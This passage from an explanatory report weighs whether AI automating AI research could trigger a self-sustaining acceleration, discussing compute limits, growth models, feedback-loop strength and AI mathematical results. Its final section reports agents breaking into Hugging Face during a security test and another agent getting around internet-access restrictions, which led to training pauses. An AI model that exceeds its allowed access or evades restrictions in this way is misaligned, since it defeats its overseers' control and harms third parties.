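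The law assumes that the work in a project is fixed, so its estimate can be too low or too high. If AI writes code quickly, a researcher can test ten variants instead of spending a week choosing one, so she may learn more than the law implies. But AI can also add to the work left for people, as in METR's first trial, where programmers had to check and repair its suggestions.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

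Experiments need compute as well as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. If AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour but the number of chips stayed the same, much of the added labour would have to wait for compute.

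How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software also works here. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important, so that 1% more of either raises research output by 0.5%, and that compute then stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with ten times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
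|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.61 | 2.1 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | About 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites estimates that range from no substitution to easy substitution, which covers every row of the table. The data therefore can't yet show whether a huge AI workforce would transform research or achieve almost nothing.

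The best reason to expect substitution is that researchers can already use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues think more labour could improve those predictions, make experiments cheaper, or produce advances that need no experiments.

The best reason to doubt that faster research could carry AI past a plateau is that some methods show their value only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grows with compute. If the next big idea is similar, small experiments could miss it. Chan and colleagues report that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available would rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software. More efficient software wouldn't solve this by itself, because it would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the largest runs by the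 same factor.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how better algorithms could stop helping without more compute. Suppose a model's capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their budgets kept growing, and might look for different methods if budgets stopped growing. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the leading companies.

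Using AI to speed up AI research would otherwise help most if progress stalled because chips or power ran short, but that is also when experiments would be most constrained, since they need the same resources. If progress stalls because current methods lack some ability, companies will still have plenty of chips for finding better methods. In either case, some delay will remain because the largest training runs can take three months or more, and extra researchers cannot shorten them much.

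### When progress feeds on itself

A simple growth model gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = R^x × S^(−y)

The exponent x measures the returns to research effort. If x is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, while a lower x means extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent y measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

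If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes S^(x − y). Each improvement brings the next one sooner if x is greater than y, while progress continues but slows down if y is greater. Researchers usually report the ratio r = x/y, so the threshold is r = 1.

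Chan and colleagues average the results of a study of three areas of AI research and get x = 1.40 and y = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, which would take about 17 months. At a constant pace, nine doublings would take more than three years. If y were 1 and x only 0.83, the nine doublings would take more than five and a half years.

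Tadepalli collects the published estimates of r, nearly all of which have ranges that include values below 1.

| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models, mainly the efficiency of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
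| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

These estimates may be too high, because they come from years when compute was also growing fast, or too low, because most leave out progress after pre-training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that the study they rely on estimated research effort from the number of published authors, which could bias the result either way.

The model also becomes unreliable as growth accelerates. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the doubling times add up to less than 19 months, so efficiency would become infinite within that time. That can't happen, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware has physical limits. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to slow growth into an S-shaped curve well before then, though they don't know when. The model is useful for judging whether growth would speed up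 at first, but it is a poor guide to how far growth would go.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The calculation with x and y assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration that also covers partial automation. They multiply the return to research effort, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates without more people or chips.

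They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use the relationship between training compute and scores to estimate the last factor at 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

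They estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when tests showed no clear gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, a little over half the strength needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the strength would be only 0.28.

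The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which includes gains from everything done after pre-training. If that replaced the threefold figure and nothing else changed, the strength of the loop would be about 1.2, and AI progress would already be self-sustaining. With a twofold productivity gain, the strength would still be only about 0.6. Research effort has also probably grown faster than they assumed, which lowers the result. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

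The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe each new point adds more than the last, so the loop may be getting stronger even if it has been too weak so far. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they found none of the possible obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

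### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. These figures imply 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, and a workforce of this size would use all the capacity that now serves customers.

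Such numbers are impressive only if many ordinary researchers can do the work of a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the usual growth model, enough first-year computing students would together do better research than he does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also used a model that treats research effort as a single quantity.

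Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of tasks AI can do. An acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people increasingly limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

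Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, where each must exceed 1. When he allows for uncertainty in the inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The speed of efficiency gains is by far the most important unknown. Both returns exceed 1 in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

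Tadepalli's result for capability depends on the disputed assumption that length is what makes a task hard for AI. He uses METR's time horizons to measure which research tasks AI can do, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining long tasks. Three doublings, which take about 13 months at the rate he uses, would leave people with only about 7% of the long tasks. Sceptics think judgement matters more than length, and an expert may need only an hour to decide which idea to pursue. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is one of the most serious bottlenecks.

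### What the pace of progress reveals

A feedback loop should eventually speed up progress, but the pace of progress is not a reliable sign of one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic and derives a reproduction number for it. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of models. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance if a company has hired more people or bought more chips.

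The public evidence so far fits a weak feedback loop. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code between early 2025 and May 2026, yet the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same pace. If coding had been the main constraint on research, the top score should have risen noticeably faster. AI may have helped researchers just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case progress would have slowed without it.

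The main evidence of something stronger is the faster pace in Anthropic's internal data, but those data don't establish a lasting doubling. Even if they did, more compute could explain it instead.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on the strength of the feedback loop. In *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year, because each stage of automation speeds up the next. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, it kept the idea of a feedback loop but delayed its forecast date for the full automation of coding by about three years, mostly because it now expected partly automated research to bring smaller speed-ups. The size of those speed-ups is also the least certain quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

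Naam found slow progress on OpenAI's own research tasks, which is another reason to expect smaller speed-ups. Those tasks are closer than a benchmark to the work AI would have to do to speed up its own development, so forecasters who rely on time horizons should give his finding considerable weight, even though it covers only a few months at one company.

### A burst of narrow progress

AI could also greatly speed up some kinds of AI research and then be held back by the rest. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low apples and leaves the higher ones. A company that starts using such a robot will see a sudden large harvest, but it shouldn't expect one that large every year.

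Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a spurt would end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The compute needed for training falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already runs a chip at half its maximum speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

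METR tested agents on a task of this kind, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, or about 4% a step on average. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of skilled work, most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000 each, and have made only small contributions so far. This was a hard test because the easy gains were gone, but leading companies also work on systems that people have been improving for years.

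Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper and passing tests while still being unable to do most office jobs. The abilities that matter for AGI would then have plateaued, even with AI research moving faster than ever.

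Narrow progress could still lead to a broad advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing its own benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its own weights while in use. These are the abilities that critics most often say language models lack. Nobody knows whether repeated small improvements would produce such an algorithm or whether that would take a different kind of idea.

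### Whether models can invent what they lack

The most serious objection to the argument is that language models may be unable to invent a better kind of AI, because they only recombine what people already know.

AI's recent mathematical results count against the simplest form of this objection, because mathematics also requires new ideas. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in finite time. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Models have also produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems.

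Some of these results are better verified than others. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the main remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture. The candidate refutations will stand only if experts find no mistake in them. When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, it warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. But even if many of them are wrong, a few correct proofs that settle long-standing problems would be hard to explain as recombined textbook material.

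Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because somebody has already stated the problem, and a proof is either valid or not. By contrast, the transformer's inventors had no formal statement of what they were looking for, and researchers don't agree on what a solution to continual learning would look like. A model therefore can't simply generate thousands of attempts at continual learning and keep the one that passes. It would have to decide what to measure, recognise when a failed attempt is promising, and stay with an idea that initially made results worse.

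AI research lies somewhere between these two cases. A researcher can test a new method by training a model with it and seeing whether the model does better, though this is slower and less certain than checking a proof. Genewein and colleagues note that models have already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in a neural network, and improved the circuits of chips in production. These results are good evidence that AI can help build better AI, but weaker evidence that it can find a new paradigm, because both tasks had a score to optimise.

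How much that distinction matters depends on where past progress came from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, which is encouraging for automated research. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the gain at large scale came from a single change of architecture. If AGI needs another change like that, small improvements may never be enough.

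The objection is therefore strongest against a fully automated loop, in which models must supply every idea. Sutskever or LeCun could instead supply the ideas and use today's models to test the methods they expect to replace language models. If coding is 40% of the work, using models for it might make the search about one and a half times as fast.

### Pauses in training

Companies can also slow progress by pausing work, even without a technical plateau. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on internet access.

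The September pause also covered running the most capable models with tools, which is how they do research. A company that pauses in this way loses those models' help with research as well as its next training run, so a safety problem could interrupt the feedback loop even if every technical condition for it were met. Public opposition could have a similar effect by limiting compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
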